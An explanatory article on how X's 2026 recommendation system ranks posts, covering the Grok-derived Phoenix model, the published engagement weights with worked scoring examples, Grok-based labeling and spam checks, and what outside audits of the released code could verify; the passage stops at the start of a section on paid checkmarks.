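The production model has more layers and longer vectors than the public version, but X's notes do not give its size. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called the public version a toy and guessed that the production model was about ten times larger in every respect.

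The August release replaced example code with the code that X itself uses. Antipov reported that it covers the training of Phoenix and the software, written in the programming language Rust, that runs it for users. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the gaps in the release, lists the live model's trained weights, its indexes of posts and the live retrieval server among the things X held back. Outsiders can use the code to study how X trains Phoenix and try it on artificial data, but not to work out why Anna saw a particular post.

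### What Phoenix took from Grok-1

In a January post that MEXC reproduced, X's engineering team described the new algorithm as "powered by the same transformer architecture as xAI's Grok model". According to X's notes, the transformer code is ported from the public Grok-1 code.

*05 Grok Transformer*, from the same lecture series as *01 System Overview*, shows that the engineers had to change little in the transformer itself. In its original mode, each item can use only the items before it, as in any GPT-style model. Phoenix uses this mode for the user tower. The engineers added a second mode for ranking, which uses the mask that isolates candidates.

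Phoenix omits the parts that make Grok-1 a language model. It has tables of users, posts and authors instead of a vocabulary of word pieces. X does not mention reusing any of Grok-1's trained parameters in its notes. The miniature model could hardly include them, because 3 MB is too small to hold much of a modern language model. The production model is bigger, but it never receives words, so what Grok-1 learned about them would be of little use.

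X's wording has nevertheless caused confusion. In May 2025 Musk announced that a "lightweight version of Grok", which sounds like a small chatbot, would replace the recommendation algorithm. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, found Grok's role in ranking unclear even after X had released the code. Phoenix is "Grok-based" in the sense that its design came from Grok. Another company could build a similar ranker from any other public transformer.

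Phoenix is older than the January release. Bekavac and Mayer found it in the September 2025 code as an alternative ranker with 13 predictions. It was off by default, and an older model called Navi did the ranking. X could have switched Phoenix on for some users without this showing in the public code. By January, Phoenix was the only ranking model that X described.

### "Every single hand-engineered feature"

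X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the pieces of information that engineers choose to calculate and give to a model. The 2025 code shows the kind of feature X meant to remove. Bekavac and Mayer found that Navi's inputs included whether the author had a paid checkmark, a reputation score from 0 to 100 based on who follows whom, and, if X had the option switched on, Grok's labels for the post.

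None of these are among Phoenix's published inputs. The model could still learn that people respond well to certain authors with checkmarks, but only through each author's own vector. Grok's labels are also no longer on the list, so the "Grok-based" ranker has less direct information about what a post contains than its predecessor could get under the 2025 design.

The claim is therefore accurate for the inputs to X's published ranking model. Elsewhere in its notes, X describes the change more narrowly as "no manual feature engineering for content relevance". This wording fits the code better, because engineers still wrote the ten filters and the rules that adjust scores, chose which reactions to predict, and decided how the score combines them.

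X kept some of these rules when it changed models. In the 2025 code, the default setting multiplied the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75, and JOPR found the same multiplier in August 2026. Other rules are new. The August code changes the scores of some posts if the reader and the author follow each other. This is effectively a hand-engineered feature, applied after the model has made its predictions. JOPR also found a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

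Such rules can be reasonable, since predicting users' reactions does not ensure compliance with Brazilian law. But they show that engineers still shape the feed, even if "the Grok-based transformer does all the heavy lifting."

*What's missing* notes that X has not published how it builds a user's action history, a stage that matters to this claim. Building the history means deciding which actions count, how far back to go and whether to include accidental taps. Because Phoenix has so few other inputs, those decisions could affect its predictions as much as the features X removed.

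## How predicted reactions become a score

Home Mixer scores each candidate using the weighted sum described in X's guide to the May code. It multiplies each probability that Phoenix predicts by its ranking weight and adds up the results. The weights are constants that X's engineers choose and can change without retraining the model.

For months, including when the March headlines appeared, outsiders could see from the code that X added up predicted reactions, but not how much each reaction counted. Leibniz-HBI noted that an early release seemed to lack the weightings, and *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter's walk through the May code, found that X was still withholding them.

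### The weights X published in August

X added the weights to the public code on August 13, 2026:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Quotes the post | 5 |
| Sends it by direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares it in another way | 2 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens a link in it | 0.2 |
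| Expands a photo or opens a video | 0.05 |
| Dwells on the post, per second | 0.004 |
| Visits the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Presses "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The fullest list of weights is in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Foreground Digital. Its values match Antipov's wherever the two lists overlap, and they also match the ones that JOPR quotes. Foreground Digital's list has two more small weights of 0.05, one for clicking on a quoted post and one for a "quality view" of a video, which counts only for videos at least ten seconds long.

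Each weight in the table reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to a code comment mentioned in a Foreground Digital blog post. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the total, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that X values the action highly. This undercuts the blog post's own advice that making posts people forward "is the whole game". It also weakens the case for a Business Insider reporter's conclusion, passed on by Social Media Today, that the system is primarily focused on driving shares.

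If Anna has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01. The like contributes more than twice as much, even though its weight is 40 times smaller. X's users may also mute authors less often than they block them, which might explain why muting has a larger penalty even though blocking seems more drastic.

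### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and within days people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. In *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, a thread posted on the day of the 2026 release, Malk wrote, "One report can destroy your entire post." *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 release, made the same mistake when it called a reply 27 times "more valuable" than a like because its weight was 27 times larger.

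The claim is wrong because the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. Antipov reported that X added a note to the code on August 14 to explain this. X also wrote in the note that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract 47% of what the like term adds. The chance of a report therefore lowers a typical post's score by less than the chance of a like raises it.

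The large weight matters when the model expects a particular person to object. If the model put Anna's chance of reporting a post at 1%, the report term would be −2.34, usually far outweighing the positive terms combined. The post would rank low in her feed, but it could still rank high in Ben's if the model considered him unlikely to object.

This also limits what a group can achieve by reporting a post together. Antipov found in X's comments on the code that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that the ranking system counts a negative reaction only if the person reacting was shown the post in their home feed. People who open a post from a link in a group chat and report it should therefore have little influence on its ranking. JOPR is more cautious, because coordinated reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside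 the formula.

### A provocative stranger against a followed account

Now suppose Anna's candidates include an ordinary post from an account she follows and a provocative one from a stranger. With invented probabilities and the August weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Reaction | Weight | Followed account: probability | Adds | Stranger: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
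| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 | −0.005 |
| **Total** | | | **0.032** | | **0.104** |

Home Mixer multiplies the stranger's total by 0.75 because Anna doesn't follow the account, which leaves 0.078. The stranger's post still scores much higher than the other one because the model predicts that Anna will reply to it, even though she is less likely to like it and twice as likely to press "not interested". The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

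Small changes in very low probabilities can change the ranking. If Anna's predicted chance of pressing "not interested" on the stranger's post rose from 0.2% to 0.35%, the post would drop below the one from the account she follows. The order of her feed can therefore depend on how accurately the model estimates the chance of rare reactions.

X changed the formula in July. According to JOPR, an original post now gets a bonus of 15 on its reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20, if the reader and the author follow each other. If the account Anna follows also follows her, its post's reply term grows from 0.05 to 0.2 and its total score from 0.032 to 0.182, well ahead of the stranger's post. The bonus adds little to a friend's post if Anna is unlikely to reply to it.

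When X made the change, Bier described it as a fix for missing data about mutual follows. In August he gave another reason, in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote, adding that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. He said X had so given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. That overstates the change, which added 15 to a weight of 5 and made it four times as large.

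The bonus also pushes the provocative post down only by raising friends' posts above it. The provocative post's own score stays the same, so the bonus helps most in feeds with many posts from friends. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter wrote that, judging by their own feed, it had not.

The example leaves out dwell time, which has a weight of 0.004 per second. JOPR calculates that 125 seconds of dwell time would add as much to the score as a certain like. In the example, the probability of a like is only 5%, so a little over six seconds would match it. If the model predicted that Anna would spend ten seconds on each post, dwell time would add 0.04 to both totals, more than the like term adds to either. Musk's plan to predict viewing time more accurately could therefore matter more than the small weight suggests, though JOPR warns that dwell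 time's real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### Adjustments after the sum

The weighted sum is not yet the final score. JOPR found five further steps in the August code, and the first deals with posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones. *x algo scoring*, a guide that quotes the January version, shows how the calculation worked then. For a total S, it was:

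- If S is negative, the new score is (S + N) / W × c.
- Otherwise, the new score is S + c.

Judging by the names in the code, N is the combined size of the negative weights, W is the sum of the weights, and c is a small offset. If they were 367, 411 and 0.01, a post with a total of −0.05 would score about 0.00893, and one with a total of −2 would score about 0.00888. Both scores are below 0.01, the lowest score that a post with a non-negative total can have. Posts with negative totals keep their order, but their scores fall in a narrow range just above zero.

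Later steps penalize some posts by multiplying their scores by numbers smaller than one. Keeping scores positive ensures that these penalties lower them. If a post had a score of −2, multiplying it by 0.25 would raise it to −0.5.

The second step boosts one little-seen post from a small account. In August, a post was eligible if it had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov adds that it could be no more than 24 hours old. Some settings depend on the user's experimental group. JOPR also found an optional mode, off by default, that would choose the post by estimating which candidate was most likely to attract likes.

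Next, Home Mixer lowers the scores of repeated authors. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit a simple formula, in which *k* is the number of posts by the same author already counted:

Multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

If the account Anna follows had four posts that each scored 0.032, their scores after the penalty would be about 0.032, 0.020, 0.014 and 0.011. Foreground Digital advises authors to space out their posts, because the penalty applies only when several of them are in the same batch of candidates. That is probably right, but an hour or two between posts may not be enough. Posts remain candidates for up to 48 hours, so someone who opens the app once a day could easily have an author's morning and evening posts in one batch.

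The fourth step multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post must start with a score a third higher than a followed account's to rank equally. JOPR found that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only their original posts are exempt. Foreground Digital also lists a multiplier of 0.5, labelled only "topic out-of-network factor" in its table, for out-of-network posts in topic feeds or from topic sources. For brand-new users, the code includes an optional multiplier of 0.00001, which would practically remove strangers' posts until the system had more data on the user. X had left it off by default.

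Finally, Home Mixer selects for variety among roughly the top 150 posts, using a determinantal point process, a method for choosing a set of items that score well but are not too similar. If five posts about the same football match have the highest scores, the method might keep two and fill the other places with posts about something else. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off, with higher values favoring the score. X had set it to 0.65.

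Accounts of this last step differ slightly. Antipov wrote that it rearranges the feed so that neighboring posts are less alike. According to JOPR, Home Mixer puts the chosen posts back in order of their original scores, in which case the step affects which posts Anna sees but not their order.

### How the weights changed from 2023 to December 2026

Twitter used the same kind of formula in 2023. A repost had a weight of 1 and a like had a weight of 0.5, as in August 2026. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an interactive guide to the 2023 code, gives weights of 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A report had a weight of about −369.

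Sources disagree about the weight of a reply. Days after the release, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the 13.5 given in the later guides. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once, so the company may have halved the figure. Or the center may have confused reposts with likes, because 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like.

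With a reply weight of 13.5 in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, compared with 10 times in August 2026. The weight of a report went from 738 times that of a like to 468 times. X also no longer lists a separate weight for replies that the post's author engages with. These comparisons are rough because a different model now makes the predictions, and people may reply or report more or less often than they used to.

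A larger difference is that the 2023 formula did not appear to use dwell at all. Narayanan approved of this, arguing that ranking by such passive signals promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at, even if they would never repost them. By his reasoning, the 2026 formula is worse in this respect.

X has kept adjusting the weights since August. The one for "not interested" changed repeatedly:

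| Date in 2026 | Weight for "not interested" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% |

The two consecutive increases of exactly 10% suggest that people adjust the weight by hand, perhaps after experiments on users. A model learning the weight from data would be unlikely to produce such round numbers.

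By December, the weight for a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, so the changes are less severe than they look. Pressing "not interested" had 86 times the weight of a like in August and 79 times in December. The penalty for "not interested" grew relative to reactions whose weights stayed the same, such as copying a link or following an author.

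The weight for a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274, and a click followed by at least ten seconds on the post now added another 0.385. The penalties for muting, blocking and reporting did not change. These later figures come from one reader's comparison of the weekly releases, so they are less certain than the August ones, which several people copied separately.

With the December weights for likes and "not interested", and assuming an ordinary reply still counts for 5, the followed account's post in Anna's example scores about 0.030 and the stranger's about 0.065. The gap is smaller than in August, but the stranger's post still comes first.

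### Did Grok replace engagement metrics?

Likes, reposts, and follows all had positive weights in the August formula, which contradicts the March report in The Technology Express that X was moving away from such signals. None of the published weights is for a post's accuracy or writing quality.

Machine Learning At Scale reached a similar conclusion. It found the weighted sum tuned by engineers "still alive" in the May code, with 22 weighted actions, although its author had assumed it was gone. The Grok-based model had replaced the older way of predicting reactions, but the method of turning those predictions into a score had changed little since 2023.

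The story is more accurate if "engagement metrics" means the public counts under a post. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explained that in the 2023 system, as a post gained likes and replies, that real-time data came to dominate the ranker's other inputs and raised its predictions. Phoenix's published inputs include neither these counts nor the old hand-engineered features.

Public counts can still affect whether a post is considered for ranking, even though the main formula doesn't add them up. The August rule for small accounts checks a post's impressions and its author's follower count. By December, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, and early likes helped decide which new post to test on people who didn't follow its author. A post's first and 32nd likes each opened another way for such people to find it.

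X can fairly argue that its formula does more than reward clicks, because the negative weights are so large. A 1% chance that Anna presses "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.432, more than a certain click would add. Clickbait that leads one reader in a hundred to press it would therefore lose more points than it gains from clicks. The formula also discourages clickbait by giving extra credit when a reader stays for ten seconds after a click, and X has introduced labels that can cancel the reply points of posts that solicit replies.

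Narayanan made a similar point in favor of the 2023 formula, which also weighted negative feedback heavily. He wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the algorithm what they didn't want, though he would have preferred clearer controls.

But pressing "not interested" is also a reaction that the model has to predict from people's past behavior. Scrolling past a disliked post gives the system much weaker evidence of dislike than muting its author. An angry reply may even raise the scores of similar posts. This fits a Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which found that the feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

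## How Grok reads and labels posts

Language models, including versions of Grok, read posts and attach labels to them, such as "spam" or a topic. Other services then act on the labels, for example by removing a post from the feed or canceling some of its points. This labeling happens separately from the ranking model, Phoenix, which does not read posts when it predicts how people will react to them.

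To label a post, X's software sends Grok a prompt that combines the post with instructions from X's engineers. Grok writes an answer in a fixed format, and ordinary code converts the answer into a label, such as "spam". The label describes the post, so unlike Phoenix's predictions, it is the same for every reader.

### The 13 annotations in the 2025 code

X built this kind of labeling before Phoenix became its main ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 Grok "annotations" in the code that X published in September 2025:

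| Subject | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Safety | Gore, adult content, spam, violence |
| Quality | Low quality, slop score |
| Content | Main category, category scores, tags, a marker for text recognition in images, "sunny" score |
| Politics | Political inclination |
| All of the above | The full set of annotations as one record |

Grok annotated each post once, and X stored the annotations for later use. This saves a lot of computation, since a popular post can be a candidate for millions of feeds. But it also means that X reuses any mistakes in the annotations. If Grok takes a joke for a threat, the joke can disappear from every feed, whereas if Phoenix wrongly predicts that Anna will dislike a post, only Anna misses it.

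After the system had scored posts, four filters could remove those that Grok had flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Grok's annotations could also be inputs to Navi, the ranking model at the time, and to a rule that adjusted scores. X used Grok's 32 topic categories, which included sports, gaming and cryptocurrency, only for internal statistics.

All of this was off by default. One switch controlled the annotations, and each of the four filters also had its own. X sets the live values outside the public code, so the code shows what X had built but not what it was running. The defaults are only weak evidence that X left the switches off, because all 30 ranking weights in the same code also defaulted to zero, and X can hardly have run its feed that way.

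The code also doesn't define the labels. "Slop", for example, is a common insult for mass-produced AI content, but Pinterest researchers Ordorica, Kiyantseva and colleagues, in *Detection and Measurement of Near-Policy-Violating Content in Online Platforms*, define it as low-quality, borderline inappropriate content that stops just short of breaking the rules. By that definition, a person can write slop without AI. X's slop score might measure either thing, or something else. The meaning of the "sunny" label is even harder to guess.

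Bekavac and Mayer warn against relying on a label's name. They point to Muse, Meta's AI agent, which received a list of blocked web addresses under the name "safety blocklist". The list included the sites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

### The political-inclination label

One annotation recorded a post's political inclination, with values that included left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the code to contradict this, as no filter, score adjustment or model input used the label.

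However, each time the system built a feed, it could log the user's ID and how many left, right and neutral posts it had served. If Anna's feed had 35 posts, the log might record 12 left, 5 right and 18 neutral. A few weeks of these entries would show the political mix of the posts X served her and, less reliably, her own politics. This logging was off by default, and the public code doesn't show whether X turned it on. The system also saved the labels in a store of recently scored posts that it kept for each user.

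X could have kept such counts for a harmless reason, since it would need something like them to check whether the feed favored one side. But the same data could help target advertisements or train other models. Bekavac and Mayer could not rule out either use, because the release does not include the services that might read the logs. They also objected that X does not tell users about the label.

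The accuracy of the counts would depend on where Grok places the political center. If Grok tended to label moderately conservative posts as neutral, a feed full of them would look balanced in X's statistics.

Bekavac and Mayer analyzed the 2025 code, not the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, so their findings do not show whether X kept the label.

### Grox and the models that read posts

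X left its labeling service out of the January 2026 release and added it in May under the name Grox. X says Grox contains classifiers, embedders and an engine that runs tasks, and that these handle work such as spam detection, sorting posts into categories and "PTOS policy enforcement." X's notes do not define PTOS, which probably refers to the platform's terms of service.

A classifier assigns a label to a post. Most of the classifiers that X mentions check for problems, but a file in the May code is named "banger initial screen". "Banger" is slang for an excellent post, so X also seems to be looking for good ones.

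An embedder turns a post's content into a vector, so that posts about similar things get similar vectors. Unlike Phoenix's vectors, which depend mainly on people's reactions, a content-based vector is available as soon as someone publishes the post. It could therefore help unknown authors, although the published ranking model does not take it as input.

The task engine runs the jobs that each post needs. Machine Learning At Scale described jobs that process images and transcribe the sound in videos, which give a language model more to analyze when a post has little text. The public code does not show exactly how the live feed uses all of Grox's results.

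The larger August release revealed more about which models read posts. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* examined the part of Grox that checks replies for spam, where one classifier grades replies with Grok 4 mini and uses Grok 4.1 Fast as a backup. Their names suggest that these models are smaller or faster than xAI's best, which would make sense given the number of posts on X.

A second classifier, which looks for coordinated spam, seems to use a different company's model. The code refers to it as Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable language models. Onyx Digital had not seen the file that identifies the exact version, so it concluded only that the code mentions a Gemma model. Still, a Google model may do some of the reading that X credits to Grok.

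X withheld most of the prompts "to reduce gameability of the system", according to a comment in the code. The public files show when the software loads a prompt and which model receives it, but the folder containing the prompts is missing. Some of the wording is still public because the code adds it when assembling the conversation for the model. The code numbers the posts, adds an instruction to refer to them only by number, and marks the first post as one the model must never flag.

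X's reason for withholding the prompts is plausible, since a spammer who had them could rewrite a message until it passed. But the prompts would also contain X's definition of spam. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how the classifier is supposed to treat, for example, campaign supporters who all post the same slogan of their own accord.

### How X checks replies for spam

The check for coordinated spam shows how much ordinary code surrounds the language model. According to Onyx Digital, it has three stages in the August release:

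1. The software decides whether to examine a reply at all. It skips the reply if the author of the original post has fewer than 1,000 followers, or if the reply answers the original post directly instead of answering another reply. It also skips accounts with a high reputation score and accounts with a grey checkmark, which X gives to governments and international organizations.
2. The model reads the thread and lists the posts that look like coordinated spam.
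3. The software discards the result unless the model has flagged at least two posts, including the newest reply. It also discards the result if the original author has already replied to the newest reply's author in the same thread.

The model flags posts as spam, and fixed rules determine whether each flag is accepted, as Onyx Digital also pointed out. The rules protect people from some mistakes. For example, if Ben is chatting with the author of a post, the model cannot get his latest reply treated as coordinated spam on its own. But the check also lets a spam reply through if the model flags nothing else in the thread, and it does not help someone with 900 followers whose replies are full of spam.

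Grok 4 mini grades each reply from 0 to 3 in threads where the original author or the account receiving the reply has more than 15,000 followers. If a reply gets a 0, the software applies the label "RiskyHighVizReply", which can limit how far the reply spreads, and stores a ranking score of zero for it.

Onyx Digital found that government accounts and accounts with a high reputation do not get the label but still get the zero. On the day of the August release, X also introduced a tool that shows some users the labels on their posts and accounts. A reply from an exempt account could therefore sink to the bottom of a thread without a label appearing in the tool. Onyx Digital did not have access to the tool and noted that only X knows how often this happens. The exemption also spares these accounts any other effects the label might have on their replies.

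X continued to change these rules in the autumn. By early December, the code contained spam labels that last 30 days, including "fast reply spam" for very quick replies, "llm slop" for replies that a language model seems to have written, and one for gibberish. From November 24, the labels no longer applied when someone answered a post that mentioned them by name. In early December, X extended this exemption to people who answer a reply to their own post or comment. A test in the previous week's code had required the labels to apply in that case. The changes suggest that X was worried about labeling ordinary conversations as spam, though they don't show how often this had happened.

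### How a label changes a post's score

Labels can remove a post or change how the feed ranks it. In November 2026, X added ranking labels for "bait", meaning posts that push people to reply, share or click. A Grok spam check applies them to posts from accounts of any size. According to X's description in the code, the feed ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post with the reply-bait label. Similar labels cancel the points for shares and clicks.

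The provocative stranger's post from the earlier example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that it ends with "Reply if you disagree" and Grok labels it as reply bait. With the August weights, the calculation would change as follows:

| Reaction | Adds without the label | Adds with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.150 | 0 |
| Quote | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Not interested | −0.086 | −0.086 |
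| Report | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| **Total** | **0.104** | **−0.046** |

Phoenix still predicts that Anna has a 3% chance of replying, but Home Mixer doesn't count that prediction. The total falls below zero because most of the post's positive points had come from replies. In the January version of the code, any post with a negative total ranked below every post with a positive one, so the ordinary post from the account Anna follows, with its total of 0.032, would now come first. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", the stranger's total would be lower, at about −0.063.

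It is not known whether X has turned this on. X added the labels on November 19 with the feature switched off. In the early December release, the system looks up the labels of the top 200 posts each time it builds a feed, but the last switch, inside the ranking code, is missing from the public version. One reader who compares the weekly releases argued that X would not look up so many labels only to ignore them. That is a reasonable guess, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the system in the 2025 code called one source of videos as a test and then threw away the results.

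Even if the switch is on, the label covers only some of the posts that make people angry. X describes it as a label for posts that push for replies. A post that insults Anna's home town without asking her anything might keep all its reply points, depending on the instructions X gives Grok. The label would therefore reduce the reward for pushing for replies, but the formula would still generally favor posts that get them.

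A mistaken label could also lower a post's score a lot. In the earlier example, the post from the account Anna follows scores 0.182 if that account also follows her, and nearly all of that comes from the larger reply weight X gives to mutual follows. If the post were a sincere question, such as "What should I bake this weekend?", and Grok labeled it as bait, its score would drop to −0.018.

X was already using Grok to punish engagement bait in another way. In July, Bier announced that authors who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their place in X's revenue-sharing program for creators. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his example of a violation, "I'll follow everyone who replies". X would also send these accounts to its policy team for suspension. Bier said Grok had become more effective at detecting such posts. How many honest authors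 it wrongly flags also matters, because they could now lose income as well as readers.

X is also testing labels that readers can see. In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* on a test of automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated. These tags could affect the feed indirectly. If people scroll past tagged posts, Phoenix may learn to predict fewer reactions to the accounts that publish them.

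### Custom Timelines

In April 2026, X introduced Custom Timelines, a more visible use of Grok's topic labels. Grok sorts posts into more than 75 topics, and subscribers to X's paid Premium service can pin topics as separate timelines.

In a topic timeline, the user chooses the subject and Grok decides which posts belong to it. If Anna pins a timeline about food, a football post should not appear there, even if she is very likely to reply to it. In her For You feed, the same post competes with the food posts, and their ranking depends largely on how she is predicted to react to each. Custom Timelines are closer to what the March headlines suggested, because Grok's reading of a post determines whether it can appear.

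The August code includes a multiplier for strangers' posts in topic feeds, which suggests that X still scores posts after Grok has sorted them by topic. If so, predicted engagement probably decides which food posts Anna sees first.

A menu of topics is also less than Musk promised in October 2025, when he said users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. X does not appear to have delivered this for the For You feed. The published ranking model takes only IDs and past actions, so it can't take a written request such as "less politics this week". X could handle requests outside the model, for example by having Grok turn them into a list of topics for Home Mixer to remove. Home Mixer fetches the topics a user follows, but X's notes for May don't mention written requests. Anna can rely more on older controls, such as muting words and accounts or pressing "not interested".

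### Errors and bias in Grok's labels

Most of the evidence about errors in this kind of labeling comes from studies of other language models. Bekavac and Mayer cite 2023 work by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who traced political bias from models' training text to unfair results in tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. They also cite a 2024 study by Deepak Kumar and colleagues as evidence that content moderation by language models is still prone to error.

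Language models have improved greatly since then, so these studies cannot be used to estimate how often Grok is wrong in late 2026. Their findings about bias may still apply, because a more capable model can follow its instructions more accurately and still apply a slanted definition of abuse, especially if the instructions are vague. X's 2025 release contained no figures on the accuracy of any of the labels.

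At X's scale, even small error rates produce many wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the roughly 350 million daily posts are spam, and that a classifier catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. (These rates are invented.) Each day it would correctly flag about 6.7 million posts and wrongly flag about 3.4 million. About a third of the posts labeled as spam would be legitimate, even though the classifier would label about 99% of all posts correctly.

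Error rates may also differ between groups of users. An average of 1% could mean 0.5% for one group and 5% for another, perhaps because the second group uses more slang or writes in a language the model handles badly. Bekavac and Mayer warn that undefined labels can systematically disadvantage some speakers or viewpoints, and that outsiders can't check for this using the public code.

Musk's involvement in Grok's training makes political bias a more pressing concern. In June 2025 he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. The request does not show that Grok's labels lean in any direction. X may use different models or instructions for labeling, and no one has published a test of the labels on posts from across the political spectrum.

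Outside researchers would find such a test difficult to run. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a researcher who submitted an old post to Grok might get a different label from the one X stored. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that even publishing the prompts and the model would not make past decisions fully reproducible. Researchers would also need a sample of the labels X assigned.

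X's code is written to handle failures by the models. Onyx Digital found counters for answers in a broken format, with separate totals for those the software could repair and those it had to reject. Other counters record how many posts the models flag and how often the software skips a label because an account is exempt. These counters measure how often the system acts, but X would need people to check a sample of its decisions to know how often it is right. Onyx Digital therefore goes a little too far when it argues that X already has the accuracy indicators it would need for public reporting.

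Authors may not learn much about individual decisions either. When the software stores the model's reasoning with a grade, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so if X ever showed a user why a reply had scored zero, the explanation could start mid-sentence.

Onyx Digital asked X and xAI why they had withheld the prompts, why exempt accounts could get a zero without a label, and how often that happened. It promised to publish any answers, but its article includes none.

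## What outside readers of the code could check

When Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, Musk said it would let anyone "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The most thorough test of that claim came in November 2026 from Bekavac and Mayer, researchers at the University of St. Gallen. They audited the September 2025 code rather than the January 2026 rewrite because they had started before the rewrite appeared and X's Help Center still referred to the older repository. Some of their findings about ranking are out of date, but many of the gaps they found remain.

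Researchers had rarely audited algorithms by reading their source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits, only one of which examined source code directly, and that one was about news apps. Researchers usually study feeds from the outside, for example by setting up test accounts and recording what they are shown. This can show that a feed favors certain posts, but not which part of the software is responsible.

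### Reading the code backwards

The 2025 code is too long to read from beginning to end, and a complete reading would still miss the settings and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead started at the finished feed and worked back toward its sources, in five steps:

1. They used X's public statements to list the features that X described as live or new, such as Grok's labels and paid verification.
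2. They found the code that assembles the For You feed and followed its connections to each feature.
3. They set aside any code that the current feed never calls. This is the reachability check.
4. They traced each piece of information to the place that produces it.
5. They classified each component by how much of it outsiders could inspect, and recorded a "dead end" wherever the trail left the public code.

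The outside readers used X's statements only to decide where to look, and based their findings on the code itself. They searched the code with help from Anthropic's Claude models, then verified each claim about it themselves.

The reachability check prevented some serious mistakes. X rebuilt the For You feed in 2025 but left three feed pipelines from 2023 in the repository. By the auditors' count, these old files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. All 36 are in the July 2023 version, with their default values, so their absence from the 2025 code doesn't show that X is keeping them secret. They include the 17 ranking weights of the time and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check, someone who found those filters could easily have accused X of suppressing its rivals, based on code that the public version of the feed no longer uses.

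### Four degrees of visibility

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The multiplier for strangers' posts, 0.75 by default |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels |
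| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content |

To show how these classes combine, they traced a reply by a paying subscriber to the feed of someone who doesn't follow that account. One of about 35 sources finds the reply, but the public code doesn't include the setting for how many posts each source contributes. A filter, whose code anyone can read in full, then checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old. Next, the system fetches the subscriber's checkmark status from X's user database and sends it to the ranking model, Navi. Neither the database nor Navi is in the release.

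Navi predicts 15 reactions, and the system multiplies the predictions by weights that the public code sets to zero. It then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because Anna doesn't follow Ben, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the score unless X has changed the defaults. Finally, the system places the ranked posts among advertisements and other items, mostly at positions written into the code.

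Outsiders can therefore see when Ben's reply is too old and where the ads go, but not how the reply gets its score, which matters most to Ben.

### What a paid checkmark does

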